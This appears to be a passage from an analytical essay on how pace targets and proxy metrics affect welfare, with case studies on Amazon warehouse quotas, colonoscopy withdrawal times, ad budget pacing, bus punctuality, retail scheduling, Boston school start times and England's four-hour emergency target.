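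Amazon's main answer is that if speed caused injuries, they should have risen as its deliveries got faster. Between 2019 and 2023, its American rate of recordable injuries (those needing more than basic first aid) fell by 28 per cent, and its rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day fell by 75 per cent. The company says it delivers faster because it keeps products closer to customers. This is a good answer to the claim that quick delivery must hurt people, since a parcel that starts nearer arrives sooner without anyone hurrying. But delivery speed is different from picking speed, and the company-wide figures don't show whether injuries would have fallen further if pickers had worked more slowly.

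Independent researchers Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared robotic and conventional warehouses using 2016 to 2019 records from more than 150 sites, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). Robotic warehouses had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more non-severe injuries, and the researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the increase. An internal Amazon study in 2022 also found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robotic sites, but weak or no correlation at several other types of site. A robot can spare a worker a dangerous lift but still bring her the next item too soon. Whether workers are better off overall depends on how many strained wrists one would accept to prevent a broken leg, so a total injury count is a poor measure because it weighs both injuries equally.

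### Rulings and quota laws

Washington State's labour regulator tried to make Amazon slow down by issuing four citations over three warehouses, alleging that repetitive movements and a fast pace put workers at risk. In July 2024 a judge dismissed all four. Amazon said the ruling found that the state lacked sufficient evidence that the pace of work was hazardous (Insurance Journal, 2024). The Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024) reports that the judge also praised Amazon's safety programme and found the regulator "unpersuasive" on the link between injury rates and particular jobs. The state's appeals board upheld the decision that October, and the regulator said it would take the case to the superior court.

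The regulator's case was hard to prove because neither Washington nor the federal government had a specific standard for injuries from strain and repetition, as The New Republic's *Amazon Warehouses Are Relentless, Dangerous Workplaces* explains. The state instead had to show that Amazon had broken a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. The ruling is a serious setback for the claim that Amazon's pace injures people, because the judge heard weeks of testimony, including criticism of Soteria. But the judge found only that the state had failed to prove its case, which is weaker than finding that the pace is safe.

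In 2021 California passed the first American law on warehouse quotas. It requires companies to disclose their quotas and bars them from using algorithms that keep workers from taking rest and bathroom breaks (Insurance Journal, 2021). California fined Amazon nearly $6 million under the law in 2024, and Amazon appealed (The Star, *Amazon disregarded internal warnings on injuries, US Senate investigation claims*, 2024). Minnesota, New York, Oregon and Washington passed similar laws. Connecticut became the sixth state with such a law when its own took effect in July 2026 (National Law Review, *Quota Control*, 2026).

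These laws don't set a maximum number of items per hour. Connecticut's, for example, bars quotas that prevent an employer from complying with meal-break rules or interfere with an employee's use of the bathroom (Scace, 2026, *Connecticut Limits Production Quotas for Warehouse Workers*). In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an optimiser pushes whatever its proxy omits down to a floor, and a law like this raises the floor for breaks. It does less to protect a picker's back, because a quota of 266 items an hour may leave time for every break and still involve more bending than Elderwand thought safe.

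The penalties are also small for a large company. Mondaq's *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws* lists Connecticut's as $1,000 for a first violation, rising to $3,000 for a third. The law is unclear on whether these apply per employee, and workers can also sue. Marc Freedman (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce objects that the law may protect workers, but only because warehouse operators will decide they can no longer do business in the state. Connecticut's law is too new to test that prediction.

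Disclosure also depends on agreeing what counts as a quota. New York's labour department is investigating an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island after workers complained that they had never received their quotas in writing. Amazon says that it complies with the law and has no fixed quotas. Irizarry Aponte's *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse* quotes one worker who had heard from supervisors that the rate was 150 units an hour but had seen managers call 250 the "new normal". A worker in that position can't tell how fast is fast enough, and may reasonably hurry to avoid a warning.

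### Colonoscopy

Medicine has better experiments on pace. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while drawing the camera back out. The doctor is looking mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and may miss one by hurrying.

Barclay and colleagues (2006), in *Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy*, studied 12 experienced gastroenterologists who performed 7,882 colonoscopies over 15 months. Of these, 2,053 were screening examinations of people who had never had a colonoscopy. Withdrawal times ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes when the doctor had no growths to remove. Doctors who averaged more than six minutes found adenomas in 28.3 per cent of their patients, against 11.8 per cent for the rest, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. They also found advanced adenomas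 in a larger share of patients, 6.4 per cent against 2.6.

This compares different doctors, so it has the same weakness as Core AI's comparison of different pickers. Slow doctors may find more because they are careful, in which case a careless doctor could slow down and find no more. Another commentary in NEJM Clinician asked whether long withdrawal times improve detection or are "simply markers" of a thorough examination.

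Sawhney and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time*, tested this at their own institution, which asked all 42 of its endoscopists to spend at least seven minutes on withdrawal. Nearly all of them came to comply, but they did not find more polyps, even though withdrawal time had distinguished good examinations from poor ones before it became a rule. A doctor can meet the minimum by waiting, or by moving slowly past parts of the bowel that are easy to see. Some may also have been taking nearly seven minutes already, which would have left little to gain.

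Barclay's group set a target that is harder to meet by lingering in one place. According to NEJM Clinician, the doctors aimed for eight minutes in total, with two minutes for each segment of the colon. The target still measures time, but ties it to the places the doctor ought to inspect.

Later randomised evidence makes a stronger case for slow withdrawal. Zhao and colleagues assigned 1,027 patients to a minimum withdrawal time of six or nine minutes. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* reports that doctors found adenomas in 27.1 per cent of the six-minute group and 36.6 per cent of the nine-minute group. It also describes a randomised trial in which Desai and colleagues recorded withdrawal times, excluding the minutes spent removing growths or cleaning the bowel. Each additional minute was associated with 6 per cent higher odds of finding an adenoma, and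 detection kept rising up to about thirteen minutes.

Leaving out removal time matters because finding a growth makes an examination longer. In the paper's own patients, each additional minute went with 14 per cent higher odds of finding a growth, but the recorded times probably included some treatment time. Part of that larger figure may therefore reflect growths that lengthened the examination. Zhao's comparison avoids this problem because patients were assigned to the longer minimum at random. It doesn't explain why Sawhney's policy failed, though the seven-minute rule may have asked for too small a change.

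Slower examinations can find more people with adenomas per day, even though the clinic sees fewer patients. Suppose that doctors took exactly the minimum times in Zhao's trial and that each patient needed another 20 minutes for everything else. An eight-hour day would have room for about 18 fast examinations, which would find adenomas in about five people, or 16 or 17 slow ones, which would find them in about six. The slow examinations find more whenever the other work takes more than about two and a half minutes per patient. A manager who counted examinations would still choose the fast ones. The slow schedule does leave one or two people unexamined that day, and they may have to wait.

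Adenomas are themselves a proxy for cancer. The review *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* links the six-minute standard to fewer cancers between screenings. *Can Real-time Computer-Aided Detection Systems Diminish the Risk of Postcolonoscopy Colorectal Cancer?* describes exactly how withdrawal time affects these later cancers as not well known, and offers careful inspection as a hypothesis. A doctor who spends longer may find many small growths that would never have harmed anyone, so a 35 per cent rise in the proportion of patients found to have adenomas need not mean a 35 per cent fall in cancer.

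A longer procedure can also be better because of how patients remember it. In a trial published in 2003, Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman randomly assigned some colonoscopy patients to have a short extra period at the end, when the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum before taking it out. This was uncomfortable, but it hurt less than what had come before. These patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the other patients did, and they were somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy.

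The extra minutes found no growths and added discomfort. If welfare is the sum of how each moment feels, they made the procedure worse. Yet patients rated it as less unpleasant afterwards, so a hospital guided by those ratings would prolong the procedure. A hedonist could accept that if the milder memory spared people enough dread before their next appointment. The extra minutes are easier to justify for a patient who would otherwise have stayed away, if she comes back and her doctor finds an adenoma before it becomes cancer. For someone who would have returned anyway, the choice is whether to accept a few more minutes of discomfort for a better memory of the day, and patients might answer differently before the procedure and after it.

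## Spending at an even rate: budget pacing in advertising auctions

When somebody opens an app or a web page, the platform often auctions the advertising space within milliseconds. An impression is one showing of one advertisement to one person. An advertiser may want to enter thousands of these auctions a day but can afford to win only some of them. She tells the platform her budget and what an impression is worth to her, and its software bids on her behalf. Almost every mature advertising platform now uses such software, according to *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022). Budget pacing is the part of the software that controls how fast it spends her budget.

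### From a spending curve to a bid

The software needs a target spending curve, which sets how much it should have spent by each moment of the day. The simplest curve is a straight line, but many systems use one that follows expected traffic. *A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version tested on TikTok. Every few seconds or minutes, the software divides the remaining budget by the number of auctions forecast for the rest of the day, then multiplies the result by the number forecast for the next interval. If $60 remains and the forecast is 3,000 more auctions, 200 of them in the next five minutes, the target for those five minutes is $4.

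One way to meet the target is throttling, which means skipping some auctions. *Real Time Bid Optimization with Smooth Budget Delivery in Online Advertising* (2013) divides the day into slots and gives each slot a pacing rate, the share of available auctions the campaign enters. Suppose a campaign entered half the auctions in the last slot and spent $8, and the target for the next slot is $4. If traffic and the chance of winning stay the same, the software halves the rate to a quarter. If traffic is forecast to double, it halves the rate again, to an eighth. Microsoft's *Budgeting and Pacing* describes a control of this kind, which changes how often the system tries to win impressions.

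The main alternative is multiplicative pacing, in which the software enters every suitable auction but bids only a fraction, called the multiplier, of what the impression is worth to the advertiser. Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling* explains that, by default, Facebook's system enters an advertisement in every relevant auction and adjusts the bid over the day. Throttling skips good and bad impressions alike, whereas with a lower multiplier the advertiser first loses the impressions that offer the least value for their price. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, lowering the multiplier doesn't change the price of the impressions that the advertiser still wins.

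The software then uses feedback to correct the multiplier. In the algorithm that Gaitonde and colleagues study, the bid is the value divided by 1 + μ, where μ starts at zero. After each auction, the software subtracts its target spend per auction from what it spent, multiplies the difference by a small step size, and adds the result to μ, keeping μ at zero or above. With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 50 cents per auction, winning an impression for $1 raises μ by 0.05, and losing an auction lowers it by the same amount. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) covers several other common controllers.

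Correcting too hard can make spending less even. Apparaju, Niu and Qi (2025), in *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing*, tried several controllers in Snap's live auctions on campaigns with small budgets, where a slight change in the multiplier changes spending a lot. They measured pacing error, the average gap between actual and target spending as a proportion of the target. A controller that reacted strongly kept overshooting, and its pacing error was 88 per cent higher than that of Snap's existing system. Averaging the spending figures over the last 20 updates increased the gap to 173 per cent, because the controller was then correcting for out-of-date errors. Smaller corrections reduced pacing error by 13 per cent and the volatility of the multiplier by 54 per cent, though one cautious version took nearly half a day to settle.

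### A pizzeria's morning and evening

Spending a budget at a perfectly even pace can waste money. Suppose Rosa owns a pizzeria and has $100 to spend on advertising today. She can buy up to 100 impressions in the morning and 100 in the evening, at $1 each. A morning impression is worth $1 to her, and an evening one is worth $3 because people are thinking about dinner. The table compares three ways to spend the money, assuming she wins ties and the target is $50 for each half of the day.

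| Plan | Morning impressions | Evening impressions | Value to Rosa | Pacing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid full value | 100 | 0 | $100 | 100% |
| Spend evenly | 50 | 50 | $200 | 0% |
| Bid half of value | 0 | 100 | $300 | 100% |

If Rosa bids full value, she runs out of money by noon. With a multiplier of one half, she bids 50 cents in the morning and loses every auction, then bids $1.50 in the evening and wins every one at $1. This plan is the most valuable, but it and the least valuable plan both have the highest possible pacing error. Someone who looked only at pacing error would pick the plan worth $200 and couldn't tell the other two apart.

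A multiplier of one half means that Rosa buys an impression only if she gets at least $2 of value for each dollar she spends. Because she applies the same standard all day, she never buys a poor impression in the morning and then lacks the money for a good one in the evening. Any multiplier between a third and one would give the same result here.

Engineers aim for steady spending because, under some conditions, it is a side effect of bidding well. Chen and colleagues show that when values and prices follow the same distributions all day, the best constant bid level uses up the budget exactly at the end of the day, and spending rises in proportion to the number of auctions. Under those conditions, software that aims for steady spending also finds a good bid. On Rosa's day, the value of an impression triples in the evening, so the best bidding no longer produces steady spending.

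If the algorithm that Gaitonde and colleagues study aims to spend 50 cents per auction on Rosa's day, it earns her $200. In the morning, it wins the first auction, lowers its bid, loses the next and raises its bid again, so it buys every second impression. This leaves her only $50 for the evening.

### The case for spending evenly

Rosa knows that evenings are better, but the software may not have that information. Suppose the evening's impressions are worthless. If the software saved the whole budget for the evening, she gets nothing. If it spent evenly, she gets $50, half of what she could have had by spending everything in the morning. In this two-part day, even spending earns at least half of the best possible value whatever the evening is worth, which isn't guaranteed if the whole budget goes to the morning or the evening.

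But even spending always earns exactly halfway between what the two extremes earn, so anyone who can estimate the odds will do at least as well on average by choosing one of them. If evening impressions will be worth either $3 each or nothing, Rosa should save her money whenever the chance of a good evening is more than one in three. Even spending makes most sense when nobody has a reliable forecast, or when an advertiser can't risk a bad day.

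Microsoft's *Daily Pacing* also warns that, without pacing, a campaign with a small budget can easily overspend before the system next updates its budget. Most advertisers prefer to spread their spending so that they reach a wider range of people and have a lasting effect, according to *Smart Pacing for Effective Online Ad Campaign Optimization* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2015). The table leaves out this benefit because it values each impression separately. If Rosa's hundredth evening advertisement went to people who had already seen it five times, a few morning impressions might be worth more.

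Platforms let spending vary from day to day. Google lets most campaigns spend up to twice their average daily budget on a single day, with a monthly limit of 30.4 times that budget. Meta allows up to 25 per cent extra on days with better opportunities (*Budgets*). *The Power of Flexible Budgets in Adwords* (2026) suggests that overspending on some days and underspending on others may improve results overall. OpenAI treats its advertisers' daily budgets as averages over a week (*Budget pacing*). Meta also lets advertisers switch pacing off for flash sales and live events, when they already know which hours matter.

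### What the guarantees compare with

Theorists judge pacing algorithms by regret, the value a chosen benchmark would have earned minus the value the algorithm earned. Balseiro and Gur showed in earlier work that in second-price auctions with stable traffic, regret can grow as slowly as the square root of T, the number of auctions. Ignoring constants, the loss over a million auctions is about a thousand auctions' worth of value, or 0.1 per cent. Gaitonde and colleagues prove a weaker bound, T to the power 3/4, for a wider range of auctions, including first-price ones, where winners pay their own bids. That comes to about 3 per cent over a million auctions. In both cases the average loss per auction shrinks as the campaign goes on.

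No such guarantee is possible against the best plan in hindsight if traffic can change in any way. Theorists call the reason the spend-or-save dilemma. In the morning, software can't predict whether the evening will be valuable or worthless, so whatever it does will be badly wrong in one of the two cases.

Gaitonde and colleagues therefore use an easier benchmark for changing traffic, in which the multipliers make expected spending in every auction equal to the budget per auction. They acknowledge that this isn't necessarily the most valuable way to spend. On Rosa's day the benchmark earns $200, so an algorithm could have no regret and still earn her $100 less than the best plan. *Plan-Driven Adaptive Bidding for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Nonstationarity* (2025) compares its algorithm with the best bidding under given spending caps for each period. Low regret there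 shows that the algorithm bid well within the caps, even if the caps were bad.

A better target curve must come from information about the day ahead. In *Robust Budget Pacing with a Single Sample*, Balseiro, Kumar and colleagues (2023) use a record of past auctions, such as last week's. They find the one standard of value for money that would have used up the budget on that record, calculate what it would have spent at each moment, and use feedback to follow that curve today. On a record like Rosa's day, the curve stays flat all morning and rises in the evening. The regret is close to the square root of T, plus an amount that depends on how much today differs from the record. An earlier method needed many months of records to do about as well.

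Balseiro and colleagues show that reusing last week's standard directly can fail badly. Suppose there are 1,000 impressions, each costing $1, and a budget of $500. Last week, 501 of them were worth slightly more than $1.01 and the rest slightly less than $1, so the software learned to buy only impressions worth at least $1.01. This week, every impression is worth between 99 cents and $1. The software buys nothing, although it could have bought nearly $500 worth. Feedback prevents this by raising bids when spending falls behind schedule.

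*Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares an algorithm with a set of spending plans that stay close to a fixed schedule. On a changing day, the difficulty depends on how far those plans can depart from the schedule. Let D be the largest gap, at any moment, between what a plan has spent so far and what the schedule allows. If an impression's value and price are known before the algorithm decides, the best achievable regret grows in proportion to D. If they are revealed only afterwards, there is an additional loss that grows with the square root of T.

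By noon, Rosa's best plan has spent $50 less than an even schedule would. That is half her budget, so a guarantee of this kind is of little use to her. If impressions worth $1 and $3 alternated one by one, buying only the $3 ones would keep her within 50 cents of the schedule. An even pace is therefore riskiest when the valuable impressions arrive in a long block, as they do at dinner time.

### Whose welfare rises

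Even when traffic is stable, an advertiser can lose value in ways that spending figures don't show. Chen and colleagues simulated a video campaign with values and prices drawn from the same distributions all day. Their controller, two common alternatives and the best constant bid all used at least 99.8 per cent of the budget. The best constant bid won 24,584 impressions and their controller won 24,582, but one of the alternatives won only 22,754, about 7 per cent fewer. They attribute part of the difference to how much the bids fluctuated. They also report that their controller improved budget use and costs in a seven-day test on TikTok, but give no figures.

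Snap's experiments also found a case where costs fell while spending became less even. The version that most reduced the cost of showing an advertisement, by 1.6 per cent, averaged the multiplier over ten updates, and its pacing error was 70 per cent higher than the existing system's. Apparaju and colleagues measured cost but not what the advertisements achieved, so their results don't show which version brought advertisers more customers.

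When many advertisers pace at once, each one's bids change the prices the others face. Gaitonde and colleagues measure the combined result by liquid welfare, which is the total value of the impressions advertisers win, with each advertiser's share capped at her budget. They prove that if everyone uses the algorithm they study, expected liquid welfare is at least half the highest possible, minus an amount that becomes negligible over many auctions. This holds even if the bids never settle down, but it assumes that values come from the same distribution in every auction.

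Rosa's three plans give her $100, $200 and $300 of value, but each counts as $100 of liquid welfare because her budget caps the figure. The measure makes sense as the most that advertisers would jointly pay for what they get. It is much less informative about how well each of them spends a fixed budget.

Good results for individual bidders don't guarantee high total welfare either. Gaitonde and colleagues show that even when every bidder has low regret, the bidders together can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the possible liquid welfare. In their simulations with data from Microsoft's Bing, a method called Adam lowered individual regret but also liquid welfare.

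In *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms*, Afiouni and Kroer (2026) study markets where the multipliers have settled, so that no bidder exceeds her budget or bids below her value unless her budget requires it. First-price auctions for single items have essentially one such outcome, and it is practical to compute. Second-price auctions can have several, and finding one can be extremely hard. Afiouni and Kroer prove the same guarantee of half the best possible liquid welfare for a broad class of auctions in which winners pay their own bids.

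When an advertiser underspends, she gets less value and the platform earns less, so their interests agree on this point. But Rosa pays $100 under all three plans, so the platform earns the same from her whether she gets $100 of value or $300. Revenue can also depend on the pacing method. *Throttling Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2021) shows that in first-price auctions, the revenues from throttling and multiplicative pacing are within a factor of two of each other. In second-price auctions, neither method is consistently better for the platform or for advertisers. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2017) finds a case in which additional bids reduce revenue.

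In *Inference Auctions*, Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) apply the same technique to people who bid for faster answers from an AI model. The bidders are also the people the system serves, so adding up what earlier service is worth to them comes closer to measuring users' welfare. Pacing can still put requests in the wrong order. Suppose one user has an urgent request worth $10 to her, but her budget is tight and a multiplier of 0.3 lowers her bid to $3. Another user with a less urgent request worth $5 can bid the full amount, so his request is served first.

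The people who see the advertisements aren't bidders, and none of these measures includes their interests. The "welfare" that Chen and colleagues maximise is a campaign's impressions or expected video plays. Viewers affect the bidding mainly through what they are likely to click on. This can work in their favour, since a hungry person may be glad to see Rosa's advertisement at seven in the evening. But a lender might place the highest value on people who can't afford its loans, and software that paced the lender's budget perfectly would show those people more of its advertisements. To find out whether viewers benefit, a platform would have to measure how advertisements affect them, including whether seeing more advertisements drives them away over the following months.

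## Schedules, deadlines and the people who live by them

Bus passengers care more about how long they wait than about whether the driver keeps to the timetable, just as advertisers care more about what their money buys than about how evenly they spend it. Transit agencies have long reported punctuality, the share of buses that arrive on time, because they can calculate it from a timetable and a record of arrivals. But on a frequent route, passengers may wait longer for the more punctual of two services.

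### Punctual buses and waiting passengers

Suppose buses are due every ten minutes, and the agency counts a bus as on time if it is at most five minutes late. On the Red route, every second bus runs four minutes late. Every Red bus counts as on time, but the gaps between buses alternate between 14 minutes and 6. On the Blue route, every bus runs seven minutes late, so none counts as on time, even though a bus still comes every ten minutes.

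When buses are frequent, many people ignore the timetable and turn up at random. On the Red route, 14 of every 20 minutes fall in a long gap, so 70 per cent of these passengers arrive during one and wait seven minutes on average. The other 30 per cent wait three minutes on average. The mean wait is therefore 5.8 minutes, compared with 5.0 minutes on the Blue route.

The general formula for the mean wait is E[H²]/(2E[H]), where H is the gap between buses and E stands for the average. H is squared because more passengers arrive during a longer gap, and they wait longer on average. For the Red route, the average of 14² and 6² is 116, and dividing by twice the average gap gives 5.8.

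| | Red route | Blue route |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuality | 100% | 0% |
| Mean wait for people who arrive at random | 5.8 minutes | 5.0 minutes |
| Mean wait for people who arrive just as a bus is due | 2 minutes | 7 minutes |

The last row shows why agencies shouldn't abandon punctuality. Hardly anyone turns up at random for an hourly bus, and passengers who plan their arrival are much better off on the Red route. Transport for London therefore uses punctuality for its infrequent routes and excess wait time for its frequent ones. Excess wait time is the average wait minus the average wait if buses had kept to the timetable, so it is 0.8 minutes on the Red route and zero on the Blue. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority has used "wait assessment", the share of gaps that exceed the scheduled gap by no more than a set limit. Half the gaps on the Red route fail with a limit of three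 minutes, but all of them pass with a limit of five.

Excess wait time leaves out the people already on the bus. A controller could even out the Red route by holding each punctual bus for four minutes. If five people a minute turn up at the stops ahead, the 100 people who arrive every 20 minutes would save an average of 0.8 minutes each, or 80 minutes in total. But everyone on the held bus would lose four minutes. With more than 20 people on board, passengers as a group would lose more time than they gained, even though excess wait time would fall to zero.

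### Fitting shifts to forecast demand

Many employers use algorithms that frequently change workers' shifts to fit expected demand. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* calls this just-in-time scheduling. The schedule then changes as fast as the forecast, which may be faster than workers can rearrange child care or a second job.

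*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how a retailer schedules a week's work. The finance department starts with the store's sales or customer numbers from the same week last year. One algorithm adjusts the figure for recent trends and the weather, and another converts it into hours of labour. The software gives those hours to full-time staff first and divides the rest among part-timers according to their availability. Part-timers usually offer far more hours than the store needs, so many end up with a few hours each.

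The clothing chain Gap scheduled staff in much this way. Its software didn't schedule people at times they had said they couldn't work, but they often had no control over when they did work. The software didn't account for skill, and managers had to override it to reuse last week's schedule. If managers exceeded their allotted hours, the whole district could get an email with their store highlighted in red. Managers faced no comparable penalty for giving staff irregular shifts, so steady hours were omitted from the objective. One part-timer worked 17.5, 22.25, 13 and 19.25 hours in successive weeks, on shifts that started as early as 5 a.m. and as late as 3:30 p.m.

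Retailers commonly assume that steadier schedules would cost them money. Williams and colleagues tested this in 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago between November 2015 and August 2016. They assigned 25 of the stores at random and kept the other three, which had already piloted the changes, in the treatment group. In total, 19 stores used the new practices and nine served as the comparison.

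Managers in the treatment stores used fewer different start and finish times and tried to give each person similar shifts from week to week. They offered a core group of part-timers at least 20 hours a week, though without a firm guarantee. Staff could swap shifts through a phone app. Gap also paid about $31,200 for extra hours in stores that appeared understaffed at certain times. The scheduling software ran as before, and managers overrode it when necessary.

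Schedules became only slightly steadier. Under the new practices, 41 per cent of shifts started or ended at least 15 minutes away from the published time, compared with 46 per cent without them. The researchers nevertheless reported in 2018 that median sales had risen by 7 per cent. The peer-reviewed analysis, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), puts the increase at 3.3 per cent, with labour hours down 1.8 per cent and productivity up 5.1 per cent. These later figures are the better guide, partly because they compare all the stores by the group the researchers assigned them to, regardless of how well each manager carried out the changes.

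One likely reason for the improvement is that experienced staff stayed longer, and they knew where the stock was and which sizes the shop had. The experiment can't show which of the five changes mattered most, and the extra staffing hours may account for some of the sales. But it does show that other schedules would have been more profitable for Gap than its usual ones, even leaving aside the effects on staff.

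The benefits to staff were less clear. The *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report* (2019) found that workers' ratings of their own sleep improved by 6 to 8 per cent. It found few other effects on the average worker, though stress fell by 15 per cent among parents and 9 per cent among people with a second job. Subgroup results like these are more likely to arise by chance, and only 48 per cent of eligible workers answered the surveys.

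The experiment may also understate how much steady hours help. Before it began, Gap had told all its stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts, which a manager could cancel a few hours before they started. Equitable Growth's *Retail workers’ unpredictable schedules affect sleep quality* notes that workers in the comparison stores had these protections too. Someone who still has on-call shifts might gain more from steady hours.

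However, people in the treatment stores didn't get more work. In the second quarter of 2016, when schedules were steadiest, they averaged 18.3 hours a week, against 19.9 in the comparison stores. About half of part-timers wanted more hours. A predictable week with less pay may not be an improvement for a worker who is struggling to pay the rent.

The software was not the only cause of the instability. Changes in customer traffic explained only 30 per cent of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Managers said that much of the rest came from headquarters, which changed promotions at short notice and sent deliveries of unpredictable size. One store expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another manager had four days' notice of a visit by senior executives and added 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare for it. Even a scheduling program designed to keep hours steady would have had to accommodate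 these changes.

Gap later shortened the notice period from two weeks to ten days, and HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reports that the company had not committed to stable scheduling. Marshall Fisher, a Wharton business school professor whom Williams and colleagues quote, suggests that retailers in general might undervalue their staff because they can see their payroll every week but can't easily see how much of their revenue depends on the people in the shop.

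### Boston's school start times

A school district can save a lot of money by staggering its start times. Suppose 30 schools each need ten buses. If they all start at 8:30, the district needs 300 buses. If ten start at 7:30, ten at 8:30 and ten at 9:30, each bus can serve three schools in turn, and 100 buses are enough. But someone then has to choose which ten schools start at 7:30.

Early starts are particularly bad for teenagers, who tend to fall asleep later than younger children. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, cite medical evidence that early high-school starts are harming a generation of students. They also argue that districts usually set times by improvised methods, which can be expensive and unfair. In the winter of 2016, Boston Public Schools launched a competition to find a better way to plan bus routes and realign start times, which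 a Massachusetts Institute of Technology team won.

The team first wrote a program that assigns students to stops, joins the stops into routes and assigns a bus to each route. In the summer of 2017 the program allowed Boston to cut its fleet by 7 per cent, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*.

Choosing start times is harder because every possible timetable needs its own set of routes. Planning them all would take far too long, so the researchers used a quicker estimate of how many buses each timetable would need, which was itself a proxy. The program then searched for timetables that kept the number of buses down while meeting the district's other priorities, mainly later starts for high schools and earlier finishes for young children.

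The result was impressive by the measures it was given. The district announced in December 2017 that the share of high-school students starting after 8 a.m. would rise from 27 per cent to 94 per cent, and the share of elementary-school pupils finishing after 4 p.m. would fall from 33 per cent to 15 per cent. But most schools would change their hours, and many elementary schools would start at around 7:15 a.m.

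Parents protested almost immediately. A child who starts school at 7:15 has to get up in the dark for much of the winter, and gets out in the early afternoon, when most parents are still at work. Some families would have needed several more hours of child care a day, and a parent with fixed shifts couldn't go to work earlier. Critics also worried that the change would be hardest on poorer families, who were least able to adjust. The district withdrew the timetable before the end of the month.

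A count of pupils who start at a suitable hour doesn't measure the disruption caused by changing start times. The count is the same whether a school has opened at 8:30 for twenty years or has just switched from 7:30, although families at the second school have to reorganise their working days. The district could have added a penalty for every hour by which a school's start time changed. That would have spared many families this disruption, but it would also have helped preserve any unfairness in the old timetable, because the schools with the best hours would have been more likely to keep them.

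The protests weren't a reliable measure of welfare either. Parents of young children knew at once what they would lose, whereas the benefits of more sleep for teenagers would have built up over years. Bertsimas told K-12 Dive something similar: "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." He may be right that the plan would have done more good than harm overall, but the district never carried it out, so nobody measured its effects on sleep, schoolwork or child-care bills.

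Boston kept using the bus-routing program, and the MIT team continued to work with the district. The same researchers had worked on both the routes and the start times, using much of the same mathematics. A new route might move a child's bus stop or change her pick-up time by a few minutes, and the district could judge it fairly well by the cost of the buses and the length of the ride. The district had no comparable figures for the effects of a new start time, which changes when a whole family gets up, works and eats.

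### England's four-hour target

In 2004 the English health service began requiring hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government later lowered the figure to 95 per cent. Managers risked losing their jobs if their hospital did badly, as NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* explains, and there were financial penalties too. The target is crude because a heart attack and a sprained ankle have the same deadline, and a patient who leaves after three hours and 59 minutes counts as a success but one who leaves two minutes later counts as a failure.

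Within two years of the four-hour target's introduction, the share of patients who waited longer than four hours fell from about 23 per cent to about 5 per cent, according to Lean Blog's *NHS 4-Hour ER Targets* (2008). NEJM Clinician reports that in nine hospitals whose leaders researchers interviewed in 2008, the share of patients who left within four hours ranged from 76 to 95 per cent before the target and from 86 to 99 per cent afterwards.

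Some of the improvement came from gaming, a form of the corruption of indicators that Campbell described. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood collected the evidence in a 2006 paper on targets in English health care. The number of patients leaving emergency departments peaked just before the four-hour mark. Some hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations in the weeks when the government measured their performance. Patients also waited in ambulances outside until the department was confident of treating them in time.

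But gaming doesn't show that patients were worse off overall. A peak just before four hours might mean that staff moved people to a ward to stop the clock, or that they finished treatment sooner than they otherwise would have. Cancelling an operation harms the person who needed it, but finding a bed at 3:50 instead of 4:30 may help. Judging whether the target did more harm than good required looking at what happened to patients after they left.

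Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, did this by studying the peak with a method called bunching. Suppose 100 patients would leave in every ten-minute period around the four-hour mark if there were no target. If 250 leave in the last ten minutes before the mark and only 50 in each of the three periods after it, staff have probably brought forward about 150 departures. Real departures aren't spread so evenly, so researchers use the pattern further from the deadline to estimate what would have happened without it. They can then estimate how the deadline changed patients' treatment and their chance of dying.

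Gruber and colleagues found that the target cut the time affected patients spent in the emergency department by 21 minutes. Doctors also ordered more treatment and admitted more people to hospital, presumably sometimes because admission was the quickest way to meet the deadline. Yet mortality among affected patients fell by 14 per cent, which is a relative reduction, equivalent for example to a fall from 50 deaths per thousand patients to 43.

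The fall in deaths could have come from the extra admissions, since a patient on a ward has doctors and nurses nearby if she gets worse. The researchers compared groups of patients to investigate this, and report in a summary for VoxEU that deaths fell more in groups whose waits had fallen more, but not in groups whose admissions had risen more. This suggests that shorter waits saved the lives, although they acknowledge that the comparison doesn't establish cause. In their 2018 working paper, they conclude that the target distorted medical decisions but still reduced deaths at a reasonable cost.

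A 14 per cent fall in deaths is a remarkably large effect for 21 minutes, and it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the target. That estimate is harder to get right because doctors choose which patients to hurry. The method also captures little of the effect on people outside the department, such as a patient whose operation the hospital cancelled to free up staff.

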